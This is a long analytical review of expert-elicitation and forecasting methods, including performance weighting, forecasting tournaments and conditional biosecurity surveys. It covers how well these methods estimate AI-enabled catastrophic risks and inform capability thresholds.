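There is some evidence that performance weights keep their advantage on new questions. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier cross-validation by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74 per cent of 75 million predictions. These predictions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be, because they all came from splitting the same 62 studies in different ways.

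A stronger reason to avoid averaging medians is that experts are occasionally wrong by a huge factor. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels, expressing each error as a multiple of the true value. The errors were "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme values were so frequent that the average error never stabilized as more forecasts were added. Averaging the experts' medians was barely better than picking an expert at random.

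For the 49 studies in the earlier paper, Cooke gives an average error of 1,472 times the true value when the analyst averages medians, compared with 3.8 for the median of the equally weighted pool and 2.2 for the performance-weighted one. These averages differ so much from the ratios of 1.46 and 1.65 because a few enormous errors dominate them, while a geometric mean is much less sensitive to extremes. Pooling distributions therefore helps moderately on a typical question and occasionally prevents an enormous error. Some of the extremes arise because the true value was close to zero, which makes any error look large in proportion. But in the 40 panels the average error kept growing even after Cooke removed the questions with true values below 0.1.

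Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, concludes that analysts should not combine experts' point estimates, however they weight them. He finds that larger and more diverse panels make combined point estimates worse, but improve statistical accuracy when experts give probability distributions.

The warning against averaging point estimates is persuasive and has support beyond Cooke's data. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* reports the same pattern in 73 data sets with more than 169,000 estimates. The evidence that larger panels make point estimates worse is weaker. In the 2025 paper, panel size and error had only a weak positive correlation. Cooke also points out that the average error was far higher in the 40 panels, which all had at least ten experts, than in the 49 studies, which included smaller panels. But if these averages don't converge as more forecasts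 are added, a few extreme forecasts could account for the difference.

Agreement among the experts did not guarantee accuracy either. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true answer on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to score well in panels that were accurate overall and badly in panels that were not. So experts who agree on where to set a capability threshold may all be making the same mistake.

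### Credentials and the Great Barrier Reef study

Cooke invented the Classical Model and co-wrote both large analyses, so results from other researchers are useful. Hemming and colleagues applied performance weights to their Great Barrier Reef study, which had used the IDEA protocol. The 58 volunteer experts were randomly assigned to eight groups and took part by email. The 13 questions were about future monitoring results, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find at a particular reef.

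Only 23 of the 58 experts scored above 0.05 for statistical accuracy, a slightly better proportion than in the Delft data. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights, 0.50 with optimised global weights and 0.60 with optimised item-specific weights. As in the Delft data, the gain came from narrower ranges, since the median group's statistical accuracy was 0.36 under all three methods.

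Hemming and colleagues call the improvement modest and stress that it may not occur in other cases. They tested the weights on the same 13 questions they had used to set them, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller. In some groups, the optimised weights also produced best estimates that were less accurate than those of the middle-ranked individual. This is consistent with the Classical Model's design, which does not reward closeness to the truth, but it would matter to a client who wanted a single number.

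The study also tested whether organisers could have identified the best forecasters without calibration questions. Some individuals did better than their group's combined answer, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings did not predict which ones. Hemming and colleagues conclude that an equally weighted group answer is safer than a single expert with impressive credentials. They cite Burgman and colleagues' *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) as evidence that averaging a group's answers generally gives more accurate and better calibrated estimates than relying on its most highly regarded members.

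These findings show that seniority and reputation are poor guides to which experts will give good estimates. They don't show that knowledge of the subject is useless, because they only compare experts with one another. An organiser has no good reason to expect better estimates from inviting the best-known virologists and giving the most senior one the last word.

### The dispute over performance weighting

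*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) started the argument about testing weights on new questions. Clemen removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised.

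Cooke's main reply is that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke explain the bias with an example of coin tosses. One forecaster gives heads an 80 per cent chance on every toss, and another gives it 20 per cent. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast for heads is 50 per cent.

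If the analyst removes one of the tails, heads lead by five to four in the remaining tosses, so the first forecaster gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which leaves only a 32 per cent chance for the removed tail. If the analyst removes a head instead, that head also gets a 32 per cent chance. Over ten tosses, the probability that the combination assigns to the actual results falls to about 1 per cent of what it would be with the original weights.

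The example uses a simpler weighting rule than the Classical Model, but under both rules, leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for the test on that question. The same should happen to some extent when analysts hold back a fifth of the questions, so Colson and Cooke's test may also slightly underrate performance weighting.

Other researchers got mixed results with Clemen's approach. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke question the work because some of its figures differ widely from those produced for the same studies by Excalibur, the standard software. They checked their own program against Excalibur, and the results matched exactly.

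*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (Bolger and Rowe, 2015) argues that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring any significant benefit. One reason, as reported in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), is that ten questions are too few to tell whether an expert is well calibrated. Bolger and Rowe say that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. Clemen also thought the method probably needed more than ten questions.

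The objection holds for small differences, since a ten-question test cannot separate an expert who deserves 0.4 from one who deserves 0.5. But Colson and Cooke report that statistical accuracy typically varies by a factor of about 10,000 in a panel of five experts with ten questions, and a short test can reveal gaps of that size. This evidence better supports weights that only exclude the worst experts than weights that distinguish between the good ones.

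The Delft analyses use the same two scores, statistical accuracy and informativeness, to set the weights and to evaluate the resulting combinations. Clemen proposed judging the combinations by how close their medians come to the truth instead. Colson and Cooke reply that the method was never meant to produce accurate medians. They add that it did well on that measure too, citing Eggstaff and colleagues' figure of 74 per cent.

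Williams and colleagues used other scores to compare equal weights, the Classical Model and the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts answer alone and a facilitator then helps them agree on a single distribution. Their panel of only three neurologists answered ten calibration questions for a planned trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. SHELF did best on two scores that take account of the whole distribution, and the Classical Model and equal weights were nearly level on these. The Classical Model had the lowest squared error of the median, at 14.7, compared with 18.8 for SHELF and 26.6 for equal weights.

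A panel of three is too small to show which method is more accurate. The SHELF group also had an advantage because its members had already answered the same questions once. The test of the Classical Model removed one question at a time, which Cooke considers biased. Still, the results show that which method performs better can depend on the score used.

Questions with known answers may not test the relevant expertise. Bolger and Rowe's central argument is that real expertise is very hard to measure reliably and validly. For example, an expert might know how novices fail in a laboratory but do badly on a quiz about published statistics.

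The neurologists' panel illustrates the risk. Six of its questions asked for percentages, and four asked for a number of patients out of 100,000. One of the three experts gave very different answers from the others on those four and received no weight. Without those four questions, the same expert would have received 45 per cent of the weight, the largest share on the panel. The expert's views moved closer to the others' when the group discussed the questions, so Williams and colleagues suspect that the change of scale partly caused the disagreement.

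Cooke (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, replied that Bolger and Rowe had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argued that only experimental evidence could determine whether weighting experts unequally is useful.

The later Delft results are strong evidence against part of the criticism, namely the claims that calibration scores are mere noise and that performance weights never help on new questions. But the held-back questions came from the same sets as the questions used to set the weights, and the same analysts chose both for the same purpose. Success on them is therefore only indirect evidence of how well the weights work on a panel's real questions, and it is weaker the less those questions resemble the calibration questions.

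### Finding calibration questions for AI-enabled threats

For AI-enabled threats, calibration questions are likely to differ greatly from the real ones. A panel may have to estimate how much a new model would raise a novice's chance of completing part of a biological attack, and there is no record of past cases to draw calibration questions from. Williams and colleagues had a similar difficulty. The diagnostic test in their trial was new, and the experts had helped to collect all the data on it, so the calibration questions had to be about existing methods of diagnosis.

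Hemming and colleagues collect general advice on writing good calibration questions. These questions should draw on the same knowledge as the real questions and have a similar format, including how they ask about uncertainty. Experts shouldn't be able to guess the answer easily, but they should be able to make a reasonable estimate. Questions about future events are better than questions about the past, and at least two people who know the field should review each question.

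To find questions with known answers, Cooke and colleagues suggest that organisers first describe the experiment that would answer the real question if anyone could carry it out. This often brings to mind similar experiments that are finished but unpublished. For uplift, the ideal experiment would compare people who attempt the task with and without the model. Nobody could run it with a real attack, but a trial that used a harmless substitute for one step would come close, and the panel could forecast its results before publication. The panel could also forecast a new model's score on a cyber benchmark before it is tested, although this would test experts' knowledge of AI more than their knowledge of attackers.

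It can be hard to find test questions whose answers will be known soon enough. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef that data would answer within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. A developer deciding whether to release a model may have less time than that. Organisers can ask about past events instead, but experts who take part remotely may look up the answers, as happened in another of Hemming's studies.

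Organisers who cannot find test questions close to the real ones have to use more distant ones, such as how often ordinary cyberattacks succeed. Hemming and colleagues say researchers still need to establish how distant the test questions can be before scores on them stop predicting performance on the real ones. Choosing the test questions therefore also requires expert judgement. Cooke and colleagues recommend including a subject specialist on the team that chooses them, and report that in the 2018 ice sheet study, agreeing on the best set took longer than writing the questions.

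## Forecasting tournaments: what track record and discussion add

In a forecasting tournament, every question is about a real event that hasn't happened yet, whereas cross-validation on the Delft database uses questions that the organisers wrote to test experts. The tournament's organisers score all the answers once they know the outcomes. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year tournament in 2011. Five university teams gave probabilities for hundreds of political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the imprisoned Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most questions had an answer within a year.

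Hanea and colleagues used the IDEA protocol with groups of about ten people in this tournament. Over the four years, 150 participants, from self-taught enthusiasts to intelligence analysts, each answered at least one of 155 questions.

### Do good forecasters stay good?

From the third year, Hanea and colleagues put the previous year's best performers together in a "super-group" of the usual size, without telling them. If the earlier scores had been luck, this group should have done no better than the others. It did better in every year it was formed, but never by a statistically significant margin. In 2013–14 the researchers also weighted the super-group's members with the Classical Model, which improved the score slightly but not significantly. They tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

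The Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament, had far more data. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of its participants on 199 events over two years, and describes forecasting skill as "surprisingly consistent over time". Each year the project put its top performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy stayed high for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, even though some of them must have been lucky when they were selected and should have slipped towards the average the following year.

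This is much stronger evidence for lasting skill than the IDEA groups provide, but it doesn't isolate individual talent because the superforecasters also benefited from working together. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues attributed the project's accuracy to training in probability, teamwork, and "tracking" (grouping the best forecasters together). *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* re-analysed the data with a model that estimates each person's underlying ability, and disputes the original interpretation of the training and teamwork effects.

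Political knowledge was one of the main personal traits that predicted accuracy in the project, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness. The good generalists therefore knew something about the topic. An organiser who recruits superforecasters to judge a biological threat can't assume they will know as much about biology as the project's volunteers knew about politics.

### What discussion changes

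Hanea and colleagues compared each participant's scores before and after the group discussed a question. Most people who changed their estimates moved towards what actually happened. But no control group answered twice without talking, so a second look at the question may explain some or all of the improvement. People who posted more comments and shared more material also scored better. Discussion may have helped them, but keen forecasters probably also do more research on their own.

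In the IDEA groups, members' answers were about as strongly correlated after discussion as before it. Some researchers worry that discussion gives everyone the same errors, which would remove the benefit of asking several people.

Participants also became more confident and gave narrower ranges, but Hanea and colleagues found no significant link between narrow ranges and either accuracy or calibration among the 53 people who answered at least 20 questions. The most active participants in the discussion didn't have noticeably narrower ranges than the others, so Hanea and colleagues suspect that people became more confident from seeing everyone else's ranges rather than from the arguments.

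Critical reviews of the Delphi method, which relies on such feedback, have found that experts can converge over several rounds without becoming more accurate. Suppose nine experts put an attack's chance of success at 10 per cent, and a tenth, who has defended that kind of network, puts it at 60. If the facilitator circulates only the numbers, only the tenth expert has a reason to change their estimate. Hanea and colleagues conclude that feedback must include the experts' reasoning to improve their judgements.

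The Good Judgment Project found that discussion helped its forecasters as well. They knew each other only by online names and had little to lose by admitting a mistake. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether discussion would also help groups whose members want status or guard information. A panel on dangerous capabilities could easily have both problems, since some members may hold secrets they cannot share.

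### Substitutes for a track record

Scoring experts on yes-or-no forecasts takes so many calibration questions that organisers often leave them out. In *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) looked for other signs of a good forecaster. They compared 21 ways of combining probabilities, most of which gave more weight to experts who showed such a sign, such as giving narrow ranges, being willing to revise after discussion, offering more distinct reasons, or scoring well on a quiz about the subject.

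They used three sets of data. One came from the IDEA groups and another from random groups of ten drawn from 4,844 Good Judgment Project forecasters. The third came from a two-day workshop in 2019, where 25 participants, mostly postgraduates and early-career researchers, judged whether 25 published social science findings had held up when other scientists repeated the studies. Only the workshop data were detailed enough to try all 21 methods.

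The choice of method made little difference. For the 15 methods that the researchers could apply to both the IDEA groups and the workshop, average Brier scores ran from 0.09 to 0.10 in the first and from 0.11 to 0.15 in the second. The individual signs performed as follows:

- **Width of ranges.** Four of the five methods with the best Brier scores in the workshop used the width of experts' ranges in some way. This is compatible with the earlier finding that confident people were no more accurate, because these weights can favour different people on different questions.
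- **Reasoning.** Participants who gave more distinct reasons were more accurate on average, but weighting by reasons produced some of the worst Brier scores. The participants were talking face to face, and may not have bothered to type all their reasons into the website.
- **Willingness to revise.** Weighting by how far people moved after discussion was the best of the 15 methods at separating true claims from false ones in the workshop. It was among the worst on the workshop's other measures and in the IDEA groups.

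Hanea and colleagues say it is unclear whether such weights justify the extra work for the experts. The plain average and the median were consistently among the weaker methods, but the gap was too small to make a strong case against them.

The most successful method used no information about the experts. It took the plain average of their forecasts and moved it away from 50 per cent, because averaging tends to make a group's forecasts too cautious. With the setting the researchers used for the workshop, an average of 60 per cent becomes 77, and 70 becomes 94. This works if the average is usually on the right side of 50 per cent, as it was more than 84 per cent of the time in all three datasets.

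The method could be dangerous for rare threats, because the same setting would turn an average of 10 per cent into about 0.01 per cent. The researchers chose the setting that gave the best results on questions whose answers they knew, and a panel on AI-enabled attacks couldn't choose one this way.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked about threats much closer to those that AI developers worry about. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to answer 172 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, some with answers due within two years and others not until 2100. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other, with bonus payments for persuasive arguments.

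There is more doubt about the experts than about the superforecasters. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the institute, says the institute found the experts by advertising and by approaching academic departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. Those organisations probably included people who were already worried. According to a passage from the full report that a reader quoted online, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where such risks are a major concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

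Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, including eight graduate students and one professor. Seven of the 14 completed the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters. Williams warns against treating these specialists as representative of the field.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The gap was widest on AI. According to another of the institute's summaries, experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent.

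The seven remaining biology experts gave a median estimate of about 1 per cent for extinction from a pathogen, more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012 per cent. But the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for particular routes to disaster, such as a laboratory leak or a biological weapon attack. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the experts had other routes in mind. A panel that estimates only the total risk would not discover such a mismatch.

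Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that months of argument did not materially change either side's views. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

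The format may partly explain the failure. Several participants commented under the institute's announcement that the discussion was in slow written threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against facilitated conversation, such as the IDEA protocol uses.

The participants did not discuss catastrophes from engineered pathogens. The institute feared that written arguments would reveal dangerous ideas, so it collected these forecasts only through surveys, without asking for reasons. Other panels on biological threats will face the same difficulty, because the reasoning that would most help their members could also help an attacker.

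### Forecasting the pace of AI

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

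The forecasters did not do better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The similar overall scores hide a difference on AI. This table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

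| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The experts' advantage may have come from a tendency to expect more of the technology they work on, rather than from their knowledge of AI. On the climate questions, the experts also expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, but there they were more wrong. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters predicted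 $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

More recent forecasts show the same ranking on AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company leaders promised in six months generally took six to 18 months.

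Some forecasts far underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94 per cent by September that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

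Unlike a tournament, Todd's review has no fixed list of questions or scoring rule, and its examples are not independent. Most of them depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue. Todd had assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, and says this was a big reason the forecasts were too slow. Forecasters who made that one mistake would have missed on mathematics, coding and revenue together, so many misses here are weaker evidence of poor judgement than the same number on independent questions.

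Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The forecasters were also close on most of the other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used in its risk model, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Most forecasters in Todd's review correctly expected AI to have had little effect on employment and economic output so far. An earlier analysis, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters on the public platform Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including computing power.

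AI specialists therefore look like a better choice than superforecasters for predicting the pace of capabilities, though organisers should expect even the specialists to underestimate it. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of earlier studies, tentatively suggested that expertise might help more in machine learning than in other fields, and proposed recruiting machine-learning professionals with an interest in forecasting. Given how well the simple trend rule did in 2022, a panel should also check what the current trend implies before it gives an estimate.

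Organisers can limit the damage from a bad forecast of AI progress by keeping that forecast out of their other questions. A virologist who is asked how likely an attack is to succeed by 2028 has to predict both how AI will progress and how it will affect laboratory work. If the question instead assumes a model that can do certain tasks, as SaferAI's did for cyberattacks, the virologist only has to judge the effect on laboratory work. Someone who is good at one of these judgements may not be good at the other, so evidence that superforecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks doesn't show that they are wrong about harm.

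### Why skill at political questions may not transfer to catastrophes

Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions unlike those about catastrophes. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the questions as mostly about events between a month and a year away, chosen so that a reasonable probability would lie between 10 and 90 per cent. Forecasters also got regular feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, where feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

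Expecting things to stay the same also works well in political forecasting. Only 19 per cent of the events in the IDEA groups' questions happened, and 26 per cent of those in the Good Judgment Project sample. Someone who forecast AI benchmarks this way in the past few years would have done badly. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, past frequency gives little guidance. The 2022 forecasters disagreed about whether to count attempted and suspected uses of biological weapons or only successful ones. Most of those who counted only successes started from a frequency of zero for most of the questions.

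The usual scores also barely penalise mistakes about small probabilities. On the Brier scale from 0 to 2, the expected penalty for a forecast is twice the square of its distance from the true probability. If an event has a 70 per cent chance and a forecaster says 60, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. If another event has a 1 per cent chance and the forecaster says 0.1 per cent, the expected penalty is 2 × 0.009², or about 0.00016, less than a hundredth as much. Yet the second mistake would make an estimate of expected harm ten times too low.

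Asking more questions would help only slowly. If 100 independent events each have a 1 per cent chance, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens, and a forecaster who said 0.1 per cent every time would then score better than one who correctly said 1 per cent.

Estimates of small probabilities also depend on wording. According to a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, people in a public survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers. The employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less susceptible, but the tournament hadn't tested this.

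The 2022 results provide no evidence that people who forecast accurately in the short term are more reliable on long-term risks. Participants' scores on the 38 questions were almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each risk by 2100, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the least accurate. Giving the most accurate forecasters more weight would probably have changed the overall estimates little.

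## Surveys asking biology experts how an AI capability would change the risk

Conditional forecasts let experts judge how much harm an AI capability would do without predicting when it will arrive. The organisers ask an expert for the probability of some harm, then ask again assuming that an AI model has passed a stated test. The difference between the two answers indicates how much the test result matters to that expert, which developers want to know when choosing a capability threshold.

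### What a conditional forecast measures

Call the harm H and the test result C. An expert's answers should fit together like this:

P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + P(not C) × P(H | not C)

P(H | C) is the probability of the harm if a model passes the test, and P(H | not C) is the probability if none does. Suppose an expert puts the overall risk at 0.3 per cent and the risk given a pass at 1.5 per cent. That expert can't consistently believe that a pass is more than 20 per cent likely, because 0.2 × 1.5 is already 0.3. If the expert thinks a pass is 10 per cent likely, the case where a model passes contributes 0.15 percentage points to the overall risk. Dividing the remaining 0.15 by 0.9, the probability that no model passes, gives a risk of about 0.17 per cent in that case.

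Once a model passes, P(C) becomes 1, and an expert who has learned nothing else relevant should raise the overall estimate to 1.5 per cent.

That rise includes everything the expert would infer from the test result, not only the effect of access to the model, so it isn't necessarily uplift. An expert might think the test itself is unimportant but reason that if a model can pass it by 2026, much stronger models will exist by 2028. Their forecast would rise, but safeguards on the model that passed would do little to reduce the risk they had in mind.

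The problem is worse when the condition is broad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe of this size by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progressed slowly and 5 per cent if it progressed rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress adds risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. This concern is about the pace of the whole field, so it would be hard to turn into a threshold for a single model.

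Organisers can reduce this problem by describing the imagined world in more detail. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, describes a hypothetical laboratory trial in early 2026 and stipulates that the model used in it could not replace a top machine-learning engineer. This leaves respondents less room to imagine that AI has changed everything else too.

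### The 2025 survey

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reported what was then the largest survey of this kind. According to TIME, 46 domain experts and 22 superforecasters took part between December 2024 and February 2025.

The domain experts included faculty members at leading molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, adds that 27 of the 46 experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. It also states that 78 per cent of the experts had a doctorate. The institute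 invited superforecasters who had done well in geopolitical tournaments.

The panel included far more specialists than the seven who finished the 2022 tournament, but it wasn't a random sample of the field. People who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity probably already think the subject deserves attention, so the panel may be more concerned than the field as a whole.

The main question was how likely humans are to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Respondents gave a baseline estimate, then reconsidered it under 13 conditions, in each of which AI had shown a particular capability in the first quarter of 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from a baseline of 0.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the written Virology Capabilities Test. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

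Superforecasters gave answers similar to the biology experts', although in 2022 the two groups had disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from a pathogen. Their 2022 estimates were much closer for less extreme events. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the biology experts' median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen was only about four times the superforecasters' (3 per cent against 0.8 per cent). An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is less extreme still, so the two groups may have had less to disagree about.

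The researchers also asked about safeguards. They told respondents to suppose that AI had enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. In the 50 per cent case, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if two kinds of safeguard were in place:

- AI companies kept their most advanced models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.
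- Major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

Going by the median estimates, the safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the increase in risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), but both measures need nearly everyone to take part. A developer that protects its own model can't assume the same reduction if a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download.

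### The Virology Capabilities Test, and when models passed it

The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material but test skills that could be useful for both research and harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which need images. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the remaining text-only questions.

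A model could therefore beat the typical expert while getting most of the questions wrong. The survey's condition was more demanding because it required a model to match the best of five teams of virologists.

Most respondents didn't expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so. TIME reports that respondents didn't know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the survey, had been testing models for this ability. Respondents expected most of the other capabilities between 2030 and 2040. The institute thinks models have probably already reached one of those, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

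The respondents' dates were at least five years too late, on a question about their own subject. The respondents made the same mistake as the forecasters of mathematics and coding benchmarks, on a test whose results could directly affect safety decisions. A developer that planned its safeguards around the panel's dates would have expected years to prepare when it had none.

A later paper, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), goes further and concludes that language models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level. The participants did the tasks on a computer ("in silico"), so the finding concerns knowledge and planning more than laboratory skill.

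The mistake about timing means that most respondents were estimating the risk in a world they considered unlikely and had little reason to have thought about carefully beforehand. The mistake doesn't by itself discredit their risk estimates.

### Do the answers fit together?

A baseline of 0.3 and a conditional estimate of 1.5 are consistent under the 20 per cent rule above only if the respondent thought a pass by early 2026 was unlikely. Most respondents expected it after 2030, so the medians are consistent. However, the rule applies to each person's answers, and a panel's medians can be consistent even if many individuals contradict themselves.

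The similar estimates for two very different conditions raise more doubt. The median was 1.5 per cent if AI matched virologists on a written test, and 1.25 per cent if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The second condition should be much more alarming. An AI that passes a written test might help novices in the laboratory, but few people would assume that it could get half of them all the way to a virus. With 46 experts, the small difference between the medians may be chance, but it is still puzzling that the laboratory condition didn't produce a much higher figure. Respondents may have reacted to whether a condition sounded worrying, without much regard to how worrying it was.

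People do seem to adjust their risk estimates when only the size of an effect changes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), a later survey by the same institute, asked 77 superforecasters and domain experts to imagine different results from a laboratory trial with novices. If 5 per cent of those using AI succeeded at the main tasks, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent succeeded, and to 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did. The last figure is close to the 1.25 per cent from the earlier survey, which makes the estimate of 1.5 per cent for a written test look too high.

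The later survey took place in or after August 2025, when models had already matched the virologists. If experts in general had believed the conditional forecast and known about this result, the baseline should have risen to about 1.5 per cent. The median was still 0.3 per cent, even though the question was slightly broader and counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage as well as those that killed at least 100,000 people.

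The two panels had different mixtures of people, which may explain the discrepancy. Some in the second panel may not have known about the test result, and others may have known but decided that it meant less than it had seemed to. But asking "what if?" may also exaggerate the answer. Inviting people to revise a forecast suggests that they ought to, and a respondent asked for 13 such revisions might feel odd leaving most of them at zero.

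TIME reported the 2025 survey under a headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The survey supports that claim only if the respondents would give the same answers now that the condition they were asked to assume is true. The institute said it planned to ask the same experts again to find out. Until then, the second panel's 0.3 per cent is a reason to treat the fivefold figure as provisional.

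### What a fivefold rise in the median means

A panel's median risk estimate can rise fivefold even if most of its experts see no change in risk. In this invented panel, only two of the five think the test result matters.

| Expert | Baseline risk | Risk if a model passes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.01% | none |
| B | 0.1% | 0.1% | none |
| C | 0.3% | 1.5% | fivefold |
| D | 1% | 2% | twofold |
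| E | 5% | 5% | none |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | fivefold |
| Mean | 1.28% | 1.72% | about a third higher |

The medians match those in the 2025 survey, but the typical expert here would see no reason for a threshold. The mean, which is the equally weighted linear pool for a single event, rises by only a third because expert E's high and unchanging estimate dominates it. A regulator with a risk threshold of 1 per cent would conclude from the median that passing the test takes the risk over the threshold, but from the mean that the risk was already over it.

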